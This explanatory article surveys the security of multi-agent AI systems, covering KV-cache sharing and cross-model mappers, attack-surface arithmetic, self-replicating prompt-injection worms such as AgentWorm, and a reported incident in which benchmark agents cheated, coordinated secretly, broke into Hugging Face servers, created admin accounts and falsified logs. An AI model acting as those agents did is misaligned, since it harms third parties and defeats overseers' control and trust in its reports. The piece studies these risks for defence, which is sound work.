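# Security risks of large populations of AI agents that share learned representations

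## Agents that exchange internal states instead of text

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, searches the project's files, edits them and runs the tests. Two or more agents that interact through messages, shared data stores or a shared environment form a multi-agent system. Developers build these systems to split up large jobs, with one agent planning and others researching, writing code or checking results. The practice is spreading. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 25% of large US enterprises were developing multi-agent systems, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than 60% of such systems will combine agents from different vendors by 2028.

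Agents mostly exchange text, which any language model can accept and people can read, but this is slow. The sender writes its message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every receiver must process the message from scratch, often along with a long history. Baser and colleagues mention a six-hour coding run in which eight agents exchanged 2,482 messages. They also cite an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on comparable tasks.

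In latent communication, agents send each other numbers from inside the model instead of text. These numbers are a learned representation, which means that a trained network computes or stores them and they encode information that the network can use. People cannot read them and a filter written for text cannot check them, so latent communication affects the security of a multi-agent system as well as its speed.

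### From tokens to a KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. The model splits its input into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of typically a few thousand numbers that represents the token. Each layer in turn updates these lists. A layer's output for a token is called the token's hidden state, and by the last layer it reflects the token's context as well as the token itself. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the most recent token's last-layer hidden state, $h_t$, by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $\mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_{\mathrm{out}})$.

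Tokens influence one another through a step called attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value flows into the result. Since a token can draw only on itself and on what came before it, its keys and values stay the same however long the text grows. Servers therefore store them. This store is the KV cache, which Baser and colleagues write, for an input $x$ and a model with $L$ layers, as

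$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{(K^{\ell}, V^{\ell})\}_{\ell=1}^{L}$$

where $K^{\ell}$ and $V^{\ell}$ hold the keys and values of all the tokens at layer $\ell$.

A request runs in two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole input and builds the cache. During decoding, it writes its answer token by token, reading the cache and adding an entry to it each time. The pause before a chatbot's first word is the prefill, as Lockwood (2026) points out in *What are KV caches really?* Once decoding starts, the model works from the cache and never goes back to the original text, so whoever supplies the cache also supplies the context.

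The cache is also large. Qwen3-4B, a small open model often used in this research, has 36 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, so one token requires 73,728 numbers, or about 147 kilobytes. The same token takes up a few bytes as text.

### What agents can pass to one another

Researchers have tried many channels besides text, several of which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Ordered roughly by how much of a model's inner workings crosses over, agents can share:

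- text, the ordinary case;
- embeddings, as in the 2024 method CIPHER, where one model sends another a weighted average of its vocabulary's embeddings, so that a message can fall between two words;
- hidden states, either the state of the sender's final token alone or a whole sequence of last-layer states;
- a full KV cache, which covers everything the sender has read and every layer of its processing;
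- a cache that a learned function, called a mapper, has translated so that a different model can use it;
- neural feature maps, the grids of numbers that a perception network computes from camera or other sensor data, which vehicles and robots can send each other;
- weights or weight updates, meaning the trained parameters themselves, which agents have in common when they run copies of one model.

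Hidden states and caches are internal states, which exist only while a model runs. Weights outlast any single task.

### A team that passes caches: LatentMAS

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LatentMAS, which several later studies build on. In its sequential form, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain. All four agents run the same model with different instructions, so each can use the others' caches as they are.

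The planner reads the question and its instructions in an ordinary prefill. It then performs a fixed number of latent steps instead of writing out a plan. At each step, the system feeds the last-layer hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token embedding. Hidden states differ statistically from embeddings, so the system first multiplies each hidden state $h$ by a correction matrix $W_a$ to get $e = hW_a$, where $W_a \approx W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\mathrm{in}}$. It computes this matrix once, without training, from the model's input and output embeddings ($\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse). On three benchmarks, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3%.

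After the planner's last latent step, the system copies the planner's KV cache from every layer. The copy holds the question, the planner's instructions and the latent steps. The system places this copy in front of the critic's own cache at each layer, and the critic continues as if it had processed that content itself. The refiner and the solver follow in the same way, and only the solver writes text. The agents produce no readable messages between the question and the answer, although Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that converts the latent steps into words.

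Zou and colleagues prove that expressing $m$ latent steps in text without loss takes at least on the order of $d_h m / \log|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, where $d_h$ is the length of a hidden state and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-4B, they put the ratio at about 236 tokens per step. The proof assumes that models encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. It concerns how much the channel can carry, and a model may use far less.

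Studies disagree on whether LatentMAS makes a team more accurate. Across nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues found that its sequential version was 2.8% more accurate on average than the same chain working in text, ran about four times as fast, and used 70.8% fewer output tokens. Zhang and colleagues reran LatentMAS as a baseline for their own method and found it less accurate than text in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in two, and more accurate in one. Much of the disagreement comes from the text teams' scores. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, with Qwen3-8B, Zou and colleagues measured 53.3% for text and 56.7% for LatentMAS, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.6% and 46.6%. The two text scores differ by seven problems out of 30, which makes the text baseline weak support for either claim. The speed advantage held up better, with LatentMAS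 faster than text in 19 of Zhang and colleagues' 21 settings.

The KITE method sends the cache of one well-chosen layer and drops the rest. This cuts the amount of data sent by a factor of 28 to 36, and accuracy is close to that of text in most settings. The receiver seems not to need most of the information in a full cache.

### Handing a cache to a different model

A cache is useful only to the model that computed it, or to a near copy. Another model has different weights and often a different number of layers, so the same numbers represent something else in it, or nothing. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), an early attempt at solving this problem, uses a neural network to project one model's cache into the form a second model uses and fuse it with the second model's own cache. A learned gate selects the layers where this helps. Newer methods replace the second model's cache entirely, so that model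 does not need to read the context.

In such a handoff, the source model reads the context and builds its KV cache, and the mapper translates that cache. The target model then processes only the end of the prompt and writes its answer from the translated cache.

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, showed how simple the middle step can be. Their mapper, which they developed at the chipmaker NVIDIA, predicts the target's keys at each layer as a linear function of the source's keys,

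$$\hat{K} = X W + b,$$

and treats values the same way. Here $X$ collects the keys from the source layers that best predict the target layer in question. To find $W$, they ran both models over 500 passages of educational web text, 1,024 tokens each, and solved a ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

$$W^{*} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

$Y$ holds the target's own keys for those passages, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the solution numerically stable. Transformers of this type rotate each key by an angle that marks the token's position, so the mapper removes the source's rotation before mapping and applies the target's afterwards. This also lets it work on texts longer than those used for fitting. Fitting took 47 to 87 minutes per pair of models on a server with eight GPUs.

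Heo and colleagues tested six pairs of models, each pair from a single family. When the cache was mapped from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, the target model kept 97.6% of its normal accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. Four of the six pairs kept between 73% and 98%, and the other two fell to 42% and 44%. On the pairs that worked, mapping ran 2.7 to 25 times faster than a fresh prefill. However, the averages understate how much accuracy the weaker pairs lost on some tasks. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the target kept 94.4% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, but only 18.2% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school arithmetic problems. A mapped cache can evidently preserve the gist of a passage but lose the details a calculation needs.

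Other teams have since added a round of training. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes KV-Lingo, a mapper that starts from a similar least-squares fit. A second stage then adjusts the mapper until the target model's predictions from the translated cache match its predictions from its own cache. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) applies the same two-stage method to newer architectures that store other kinds of state alongside keys and values. In *BridgeKV* (2026), a large model reads and a small one writes, and training moves the small model's predictions closer to the large model's.

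Mappers now also work between model families. Using the mapper in *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), a Llama model that continued from a Ministral model's cache kept 96.9% of its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions but 67.8% on competition mathematics, so calculation remains a weakness. The translators in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026), which link Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, recovered 95.0% of the target's native accuracy on closed-set questions. All of these results measure how well the target answers ordinary questions, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether its safety training still works after translation.

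Baser and colleagues describe how a mapped handoff would work in a product. A user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and the bug report links to a web page. The assistant's main agent is a large model that its developer has safety-tested and hardened. To save money, it sends a cheaper subagent to read the report and the page. Today the subagent would write back a summary. With a mapper, the main agent receives the subagent's cache in translated form and writes the fix without having processed the page.

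### What developers gain and what it costs

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons in which the text team and the latent team have the same roles and questions. The 65 questions came from HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the relevant facts among several participants so that none can answer alone. Each specialist agent received part of the evidence, then sent a coordinator either a short written statement (the text condition) or its full KV cache, including the cache of the evidence it had read (the latent condition). Every agent ran Qwen3-4B.

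| | Text | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the key exactly | 0.231 | 0.338 |
| Word overlap with the key (F1) | 0.369 | 0.486 |
| Estimated time per question | 3.009 s | 2.379 s |
| KV cache moved per question | none | about 279 MB |

Agents that exchanged latent states answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 15 for agents that exchanged text, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Two other tests also favored latent states. Qwen3-8B scored 0.415 with latent states and 0.262 with text on the same 65 questions (p = 0.03). On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several articles, Qwen3-4B scored 0.450 with latent states and 0.244 with text.

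The cause of the gain remains uncertain. The latent coordinator had the specialists' evidence in cached form, while the text coordinator had only their short statements, so the comparison partly measured the effect of having more information. Brito and Baquero also gave a single model all the evidence as text, and it scored 0.277, which suggests that access to the evidence explains some, but perhaps not all, of the difference.

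The times are also estimates. They assume the specialists work in parallel, but in the experiment the specialists ran one after another on a single machine, and no cache crossed a network. Moving 279 MB over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 0.22 seconds, about a third of the time saved.

The adapter in *Latent Cache Flow* sends a compressed summary of the information the receiving agent does not yet have. It takes up 13 MB, compared with 956 MB for one from *Cache-to-Cache*. In early experiments with agents that had read different material, it was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text and 23% more accurate.

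### How far deployment has come

Storing and moving caches within a single model is routine by late 2026. Agents are a large part of the reason, because a coding agent sends its whole growing history back to the model at every turn. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of coding-agent sessions, reports that such workloads now dominate production traffic and that more than 95% of the lookups in its data find a reusable cache. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can keep caches in ordinary memory, on disk or in cloud storage and share them between machines, as *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes. vLLM can also run prefill on one machine and decoding on another. Red Hat sells a product with the same kind of offloading. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026)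 reports that throughput rose to 5.8 times its previous level and the wait for the first token fell from 60 seconds to 10. *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo* (2026) says that NVIDIA's Dynamo software recognises sessions from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, as well as the subagents those sessions start, where the agent identifies them.

This kind of reuse differs from latent communication in a way that affects security. vLLM's disk store files each piece of cache under a name derived from the tokens it covers, so only a request containing the same tokens can retrieve it. That text can be inspected, and an intact cache only saves the work of processing it again. In LatentMAS, part of what an agent receives does not correspond to any text. In a mapped handoff, the text may exist somewhere, but the model that answers has not processed it.

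Mapping between models is much newer. Heo and colleagues published their mapper in August 2026, and KV-Lingo followed in September. Baser and colleagues point to an early hosted service, which the company OneTriangle described on November 4. Anyone can download the 30 translators of *kvloom*, but each works for only one ordered pair of models and one dataset. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) describes a server that would decide, at every switch between models, whether to reuse a cache, map it or have the new model read the text from the start. Most agents still send each other text. The published experiments on latent teams and mappers use open models, mainly with 3 to 32 billion parameters and in one case 70 billion. The behavior of the largest commercial models is untested.

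### Terms for the security of these exchanges

Security engineers classify harms by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can obtain it. A cache threatens confidentiality if whoever holds it can recover the prompt. Integrity means that data and behaviour change only as authorised people intend. It fails, for example, when the target continues from a cache that someone has tampered with. Availability means that the system keeps working, which a garbled cache can prevent.

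The risk also depends on the attacker's position. An endpoint attacker controls an agent that sends data and can make that data harmful from the start. An on-path attacker alters legitimate data after it is sent, for example in a storage system between two agents. Brito and Baquero distinguish the two because a cryptographic check on a cache detects tampering after the data is sent, but not harmful data signed by a compromised sender. They also grade attackers by whether they can write misleading text, overwrite internal states, or use the model's weights to compute the most damaging change, which is called a white-box attack.

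Two attacks on language models recur throughout the literature. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that makes a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone, not necessarily the user, plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Some models comply with a fair number of harmful requests even when nobody tries to trick them, so the rate means little without a baseline. Baser and colleagues therefore report the change in the rate, in percentage points, when the target model continues from another model's cache instead of reading the same prompt itself.

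## Why more agents mean more ways in

A system's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to influence it or extract something from it. For a single agent, this includes the user's messages, the web pages and files the agent reads, its tools and its memory. Each added agent brings its own set of these and connects to the agents already there, so the number of connections grows faster than the number of agents.

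### What grows with the number of agents

If each agent in a system reads something from outside it, the number of entry points grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) treats every agent as a separate attack surface and as a possible route for harm to reach the others.

The number of channels grows faster than the number of agents. Each of $n$ agents can send data to $n-1$ others, which makes up to $n(n-1)$ directed channels. Ten agents have at most 90 channels, and 1,000 agents have at most 999,000. On each channel, an on-path attacker might alter data, and the receiver has to decide how far to trust the sender. Designers rarely connect every agent to every other. If one of the 1,000 agents coordinates the rest and all messages pass through it, 1,998 directed channels are enough, but whoever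 controls the coordinator controls all the traffic.

A shared store, such as a common memory, a folder of files or a pool of caches, undoes much of that reduction. A thousand agents need only 2,000 connections to it, one per agent for reading and one for writing. But any agent can read what another writes, so the store reopens all 999,000 paths between them.

Agents also need credentials (passwords, tokens and keys) to use other systems. If each agent has its own, the operator must issue, protect and revoke $n$ of them. If they share one, an attacker who steals it can access everything it opens, and the operator can no longer tell from the logs which agent acted. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service. When those agents delegate work to one another, it can become impossible to tell which of them took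 a given action.

Delegation also extends a user's trust to agents the user never chose. Suppose a user trusts agent A, which gives part of the job to B, which relies on a summary from C. An attacker who plants text on a page that C reads may influence an action that A takes with the user's permissions. Among 1,000 fully connected agents, there are about 997 million possible chains of three, so operators can't review each one and can only limit them with general rules. Some attacks exist only because of delegation. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which compares single-agent and multi-agent web systems on the same tasks with the same tools, describes a "Telephone Loop", in which an attacker who controls only web content gets agents to pass a task around in a circle.

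### The odds that one agent falls, and what a shared store does to them

Suppose an attacker has a probability $p$ of compromising any one agent, and that success against one agent makes success against another neither more nor less likely. All $n$ agents then escape with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one compromised}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the probability that at least one agent is compromised is about 1% for 10 agents, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Each agent might be safe enough to run alone, but a large population gives the attacker many chances to compromise one.

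*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures for OpenClaw, a multi-agent system that people run on their own machines and in which a model's output can trigger commands. The probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven agents under a rule that the system carries out an action if any one of them proposes it. The formula for independent failures gives 0.85. The paper's model of this rule uses the same formula, so the close match illustrates the arithmetic and is weak evidence that real agents fail independently.

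Independence is the most doubtful assumption here. If all 1,000 agents are copies of one model with the same weakness, an input that works on one may work on all. In the extreme case, the chance of any compromise stays at 0.1%, but when it happens the attacker gets all 1,000 agents. The average number of compromised agents is one whether they fail independently or all together. Real populations probably lie between these two cases, and an operator who plans only for agents failing one at a time will be unprepared for many failing at once.

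Shared memory exposes more agents to an attack even if agents fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. Without shared memory, the attacker can expect to control one agent, and the damage stays with that agent and those it talks to. If all 1,000 agents read a common memory, and any compromised agent writes a bad entry to it, there is a 63% chance that every agent reads a bad entry. The expected number of agents exposed rises from 1 to about 632. Some exposed agents may ignore or reject the entry, but it also reaches agents that start work after the attacker has gone. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, calls shared memory a high-risk surface for this reason, and notes that a compromise is much harder to undo once it involves stored state. If agents copy the bad entry into their own output, the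 attack can spread by itself, as the next section discusses.

How a store looks up its entries affects which requests a bad entry can reach. vLLM's disk store looks entries up by their tokens, so a bad entry for a popular set of instructions, for example, would reach every request that begins with those instructions, but no others.

Most of this section relies on arithmetic because few experiments have involved large populations of agents. *WebWeaver* (2026) reports that research systems and practical deployments typically use 2 to 10 agents, and its own tests use at most 20.

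### Safe agents in an unsafe system

The counting so far assumes that something goes wrong in at least one agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the stronger claim that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system, so testing them one at a time cannot show that the whole is secure.

They trace this to several features of such systems. Agents hold different information, so a harmful plan can go unrecognised because no agent sees enough of it. Small disturbances can grow as they pass through a network. A group may also behave as though it had aims that none of its members has. Attackers can target the shared state through which agents coordinate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that monitoring may not reveal the problem, because agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text even when an overseer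 reads all of it.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the basic claim with a very small example. Let $u_1$ be the ability to read customer records, $u_2$ the ability to send email outside the company, and $f$ the forbidden result, a leak of customer data. One rule connects them: whoever has both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can bring about $f$. Write $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything that becomes reachable from a set of abilities $A$ by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

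$$f \notin \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}), \qquad f \notin \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}), \qquad f \in \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}).$$

When leaking data requires two abilities, an agent with only one of them passes a safety check, but two agents with one ability each can leak the data together.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such attacks for decades. The proof shows that checking components individually is not enough in principle, but it does not show how often this matters in practice. In 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Most of these joint dependencies are presumably harmless. The framework also suggests pooling the abilities of all the agents and computing what they can reach together. The computation is fast, but somebody first has to write down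 the rules, and the list is unlikely to be complete for agents that act through free-form language.

Experiments partly support the claim. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, in which an attacker split the work of producing vulnerable code between two models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but tended to refuse harmful requests, while Llama 2 70B was less capable and had been jailbroken. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone reached 3%. Because one model had been jailbroken, the result is evidence of the risk of pairing a capable model with a compliant one, but it doesn't show that combining two safe agents is risky.

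*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. The researchers gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams running the same model, and varied only how the team divided work, communicated and used memory. In a star, a planner gives orders to specialists that do not communicate with one another. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, all agents communicate directly. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed in full.

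| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Most teams did worse than the single agent, and a browser team with two specialists did worst of all on that benchmark, at 38%. This is probably because a specialist that only clicks or fills in forms gets an instruction such as "click this button" and cannot see what the click is for. In the browser mesh, every agent saw the whole task and could refuse it. The drops from 10 browser tasks to 5 and 7 and the rise from 2 desktop tasks to 7 are small enough to be chance, but the increases for browsing and coding are too large.

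Among coding agents, shared memory raised the rate of harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in a star network but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in a mesh network. Among browser agents in a mesh network, it raised the success rate on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6% and left the rate of harmful completions almost unchanged.

The model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks, however the team divided the work. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% when it worked alone to 40% with two specialists. Strong safety training can therefore remove most of this effect, although Hagag and colleagues found that even strong models became more vulnerable on desktop tasks under simple delegation. Their attacker was always a malicious user, so the results do not extend to prompt injection or to an agent working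 against its own team.

### When agents check each other

More agents can also make a system harder to attack, if the attacker has to fool several of them at once. Jamshidi and colleagues contrast the any-one rule with one that requires a majority to agree before the system acts. If an attacker compromises each of seven agents independently with probability 0.24, the chance of compromising four or more is about 6%, compared with 24% for a single agent and 86% for seven agents under the any-one rule.

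The gain from majority voting depends on the agents failing independently. If one injected text fools either all seven agents or none, the majority rule leaves the risk at 24%. Voting among copies of the same model that all read the same poisoned page may therefore add little protection. Requiring all agents to agree protects integrity but reduces availability, because a single compromised agent can block every action.

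Voting at least ensures that several agents look at a proposed action, whereas in an ordinary team every agent may fail to check it. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in humans since the 1960s, called diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group are less likely to step in when each can assume that someone else will. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models, using experiments with no attacker and no conflict of interest among the agents.

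In the main experiment, a single agent or a team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 comes to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between the two goals, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught. Each team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who did not communicate with one another.

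Teams generally favored low cost over safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But when the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on its own or in a team on a different task are evidently a poor guide to how safely it will work in a team on a given task.

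Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points, so these behaviors explained 84% of the gap.

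That figure is tentative. Another Claude model labeled the behaviors knowing each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The coders were also not simply careless, since developers usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can cause harm too.

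Adding more checking did not reliably close the safety gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to about the level of single agents. The lead restored the missing testing and repair. The specification hardly affected either, but seems to have made the agents more cautious in general. In the news task, the combination closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

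A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, also improved teams that wrote consulting proposals. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently. The findings still matter for security because an attacker benefits when no agent is looking at the whole system.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a population of agents far larger than those in the experiments began to cooperate without permission. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave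 notes for one another in an internal service they all used.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that gave the group information but were likely to ruin their own chances on the test.

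Roughly 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but by July 13 they had not found the general method they sought for fooling the scorer.

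In the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and rebuilt a compromised cluster of machines. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the activity. It reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

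Several of the factors counted earlier in this section contributed to the attack. The message board was a shared store, so a discovery by one agent was soon available to hundreds. Earlier that summer, many of OpenAI's research workloads had also shared a single credential for the service that hosted the messages. The agents also tended to act alike. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack soon joined it. Most were copies of two models, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the set that no model had solved, so a message that persuaded one agent was likely to persuade others.

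Responsibility was unclear among people too. An alert on June 27 led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Incident response leaders did not yet recognise how significant the communication was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

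The incident shows how much a large population of agents can do through a shared channel. But it is not a clear example of safe agents forming an unsafe system, because many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use.

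These agents exchanged text and files, not hidden states or KV caches, so investigators could later read the messages, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But a small fraction of the activity was missing, and there was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries about the commands they ran, though only in small tests as far as METR could tell.

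## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

A compromised agent does more damage if it can compromise the agents it talks to, because the attacker then has to succeed only once. Since 2024, several research teams have built attacks that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. Most of these teams use a model from epidemiology to predict how far such an attack would spread.

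### The epidemic model

Let $p$ be the share of agents that are infected, meaning that they carry something that makes them misbehave and pass it on. In the simplest model, this share changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \beta p(1-p) - \gamma p.$$

The first term counts new infections. The rate $\beta$ is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts per round, multiplied by the probability that a contact causes infection. The factor $1-p$ excludes contacts with agents that are already infected. The second term counts recoveries, where $\gamma$ is the share of infected agents cleaned or reset each round.

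While few agents are infected, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the infected share $p$ grows at the rate $\beta-\gamma$. The infection therefore persists only if $\beta$ exceeds $\gamma$, and the infected share then levels off at $1-\gamma/\beta$. Suppose an infected agent reaches five others per round and has a 10% chance of infecting each, so that $\beta = 0.5$. If operators clean 10% of the infected agents per round ($\gamma = 0.1$), the infection settles at 80% of the population. To end it by cleaning alone, they would have to clean at least half of the infected agents every round.

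An infection that spreads between agents is easy to miss early on. Suppose one agent in a million is infected, nobody cleans up, and each infected agent infects one random partner per round. The number of infected agents doubles each round at first. After 10 rounds, 0.1% of agents are infected, and an operator who inspected 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding an infected one. Growth slows as more of the partners are already infected, but the share still reaches 65% after 20 rounds, 88% after 21, 98.5% after 22 and 99.98% after 23.

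### The first experiments

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. Each agent kept an album of up to ten images. In every round the agents paired up at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other stored the image and answered. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and would produce a specified harmful sentence on seeing it. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the altered one out of its album. Only the questioner could pass an image on, which halves the rate of new infections, so the infection persists only if $\beta > 2\gamma$, where $\beta$ is the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner and $\gamma$ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round.

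Of 256 agents, about 90% had produced the harmful sentence by round 16 and more than 99% by round 24. A text prompt that asked agents to spread harmful content infected none of them. Agents recover faster when their albums hold fewer images. In one setting, cutting each agent's album from ten images to two reduced the share infected at round 16 from 78% to 54%.

In the best-known run, nearly all of a million agents were infected within 32 rounds. To save computation, the researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. By their formula, starting from a single agent would add about 14 rounds, since the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. A bigger limitation is that the software stored every image the agents received and did the copying, so the attacker never had to persuade an agent to pass anything on.

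*Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that text can spread in a similar way. Injected instructions that told agents to repeat them worked better in most scenarios than ones that didn't, although the tests mainly covered simple multi-agent systems.

### Experiments with working agent software

Later studies used agents with files, tools and long-term memory. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. Their attacker could post in channels that the agents read, publish add-on packages and control a web page, but had no access to the agents' machines. A trial counted as a success only if the victim wrote the malicious instructions into its own configuration file, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, with success rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

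OpenClaw reloads its configuration file at every start, so a restart doesn't clean an infected agent. In a follow-up of 90 infections, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts in every case. For such agents, $\gamma$ depends on how often someone checks and restores the files.

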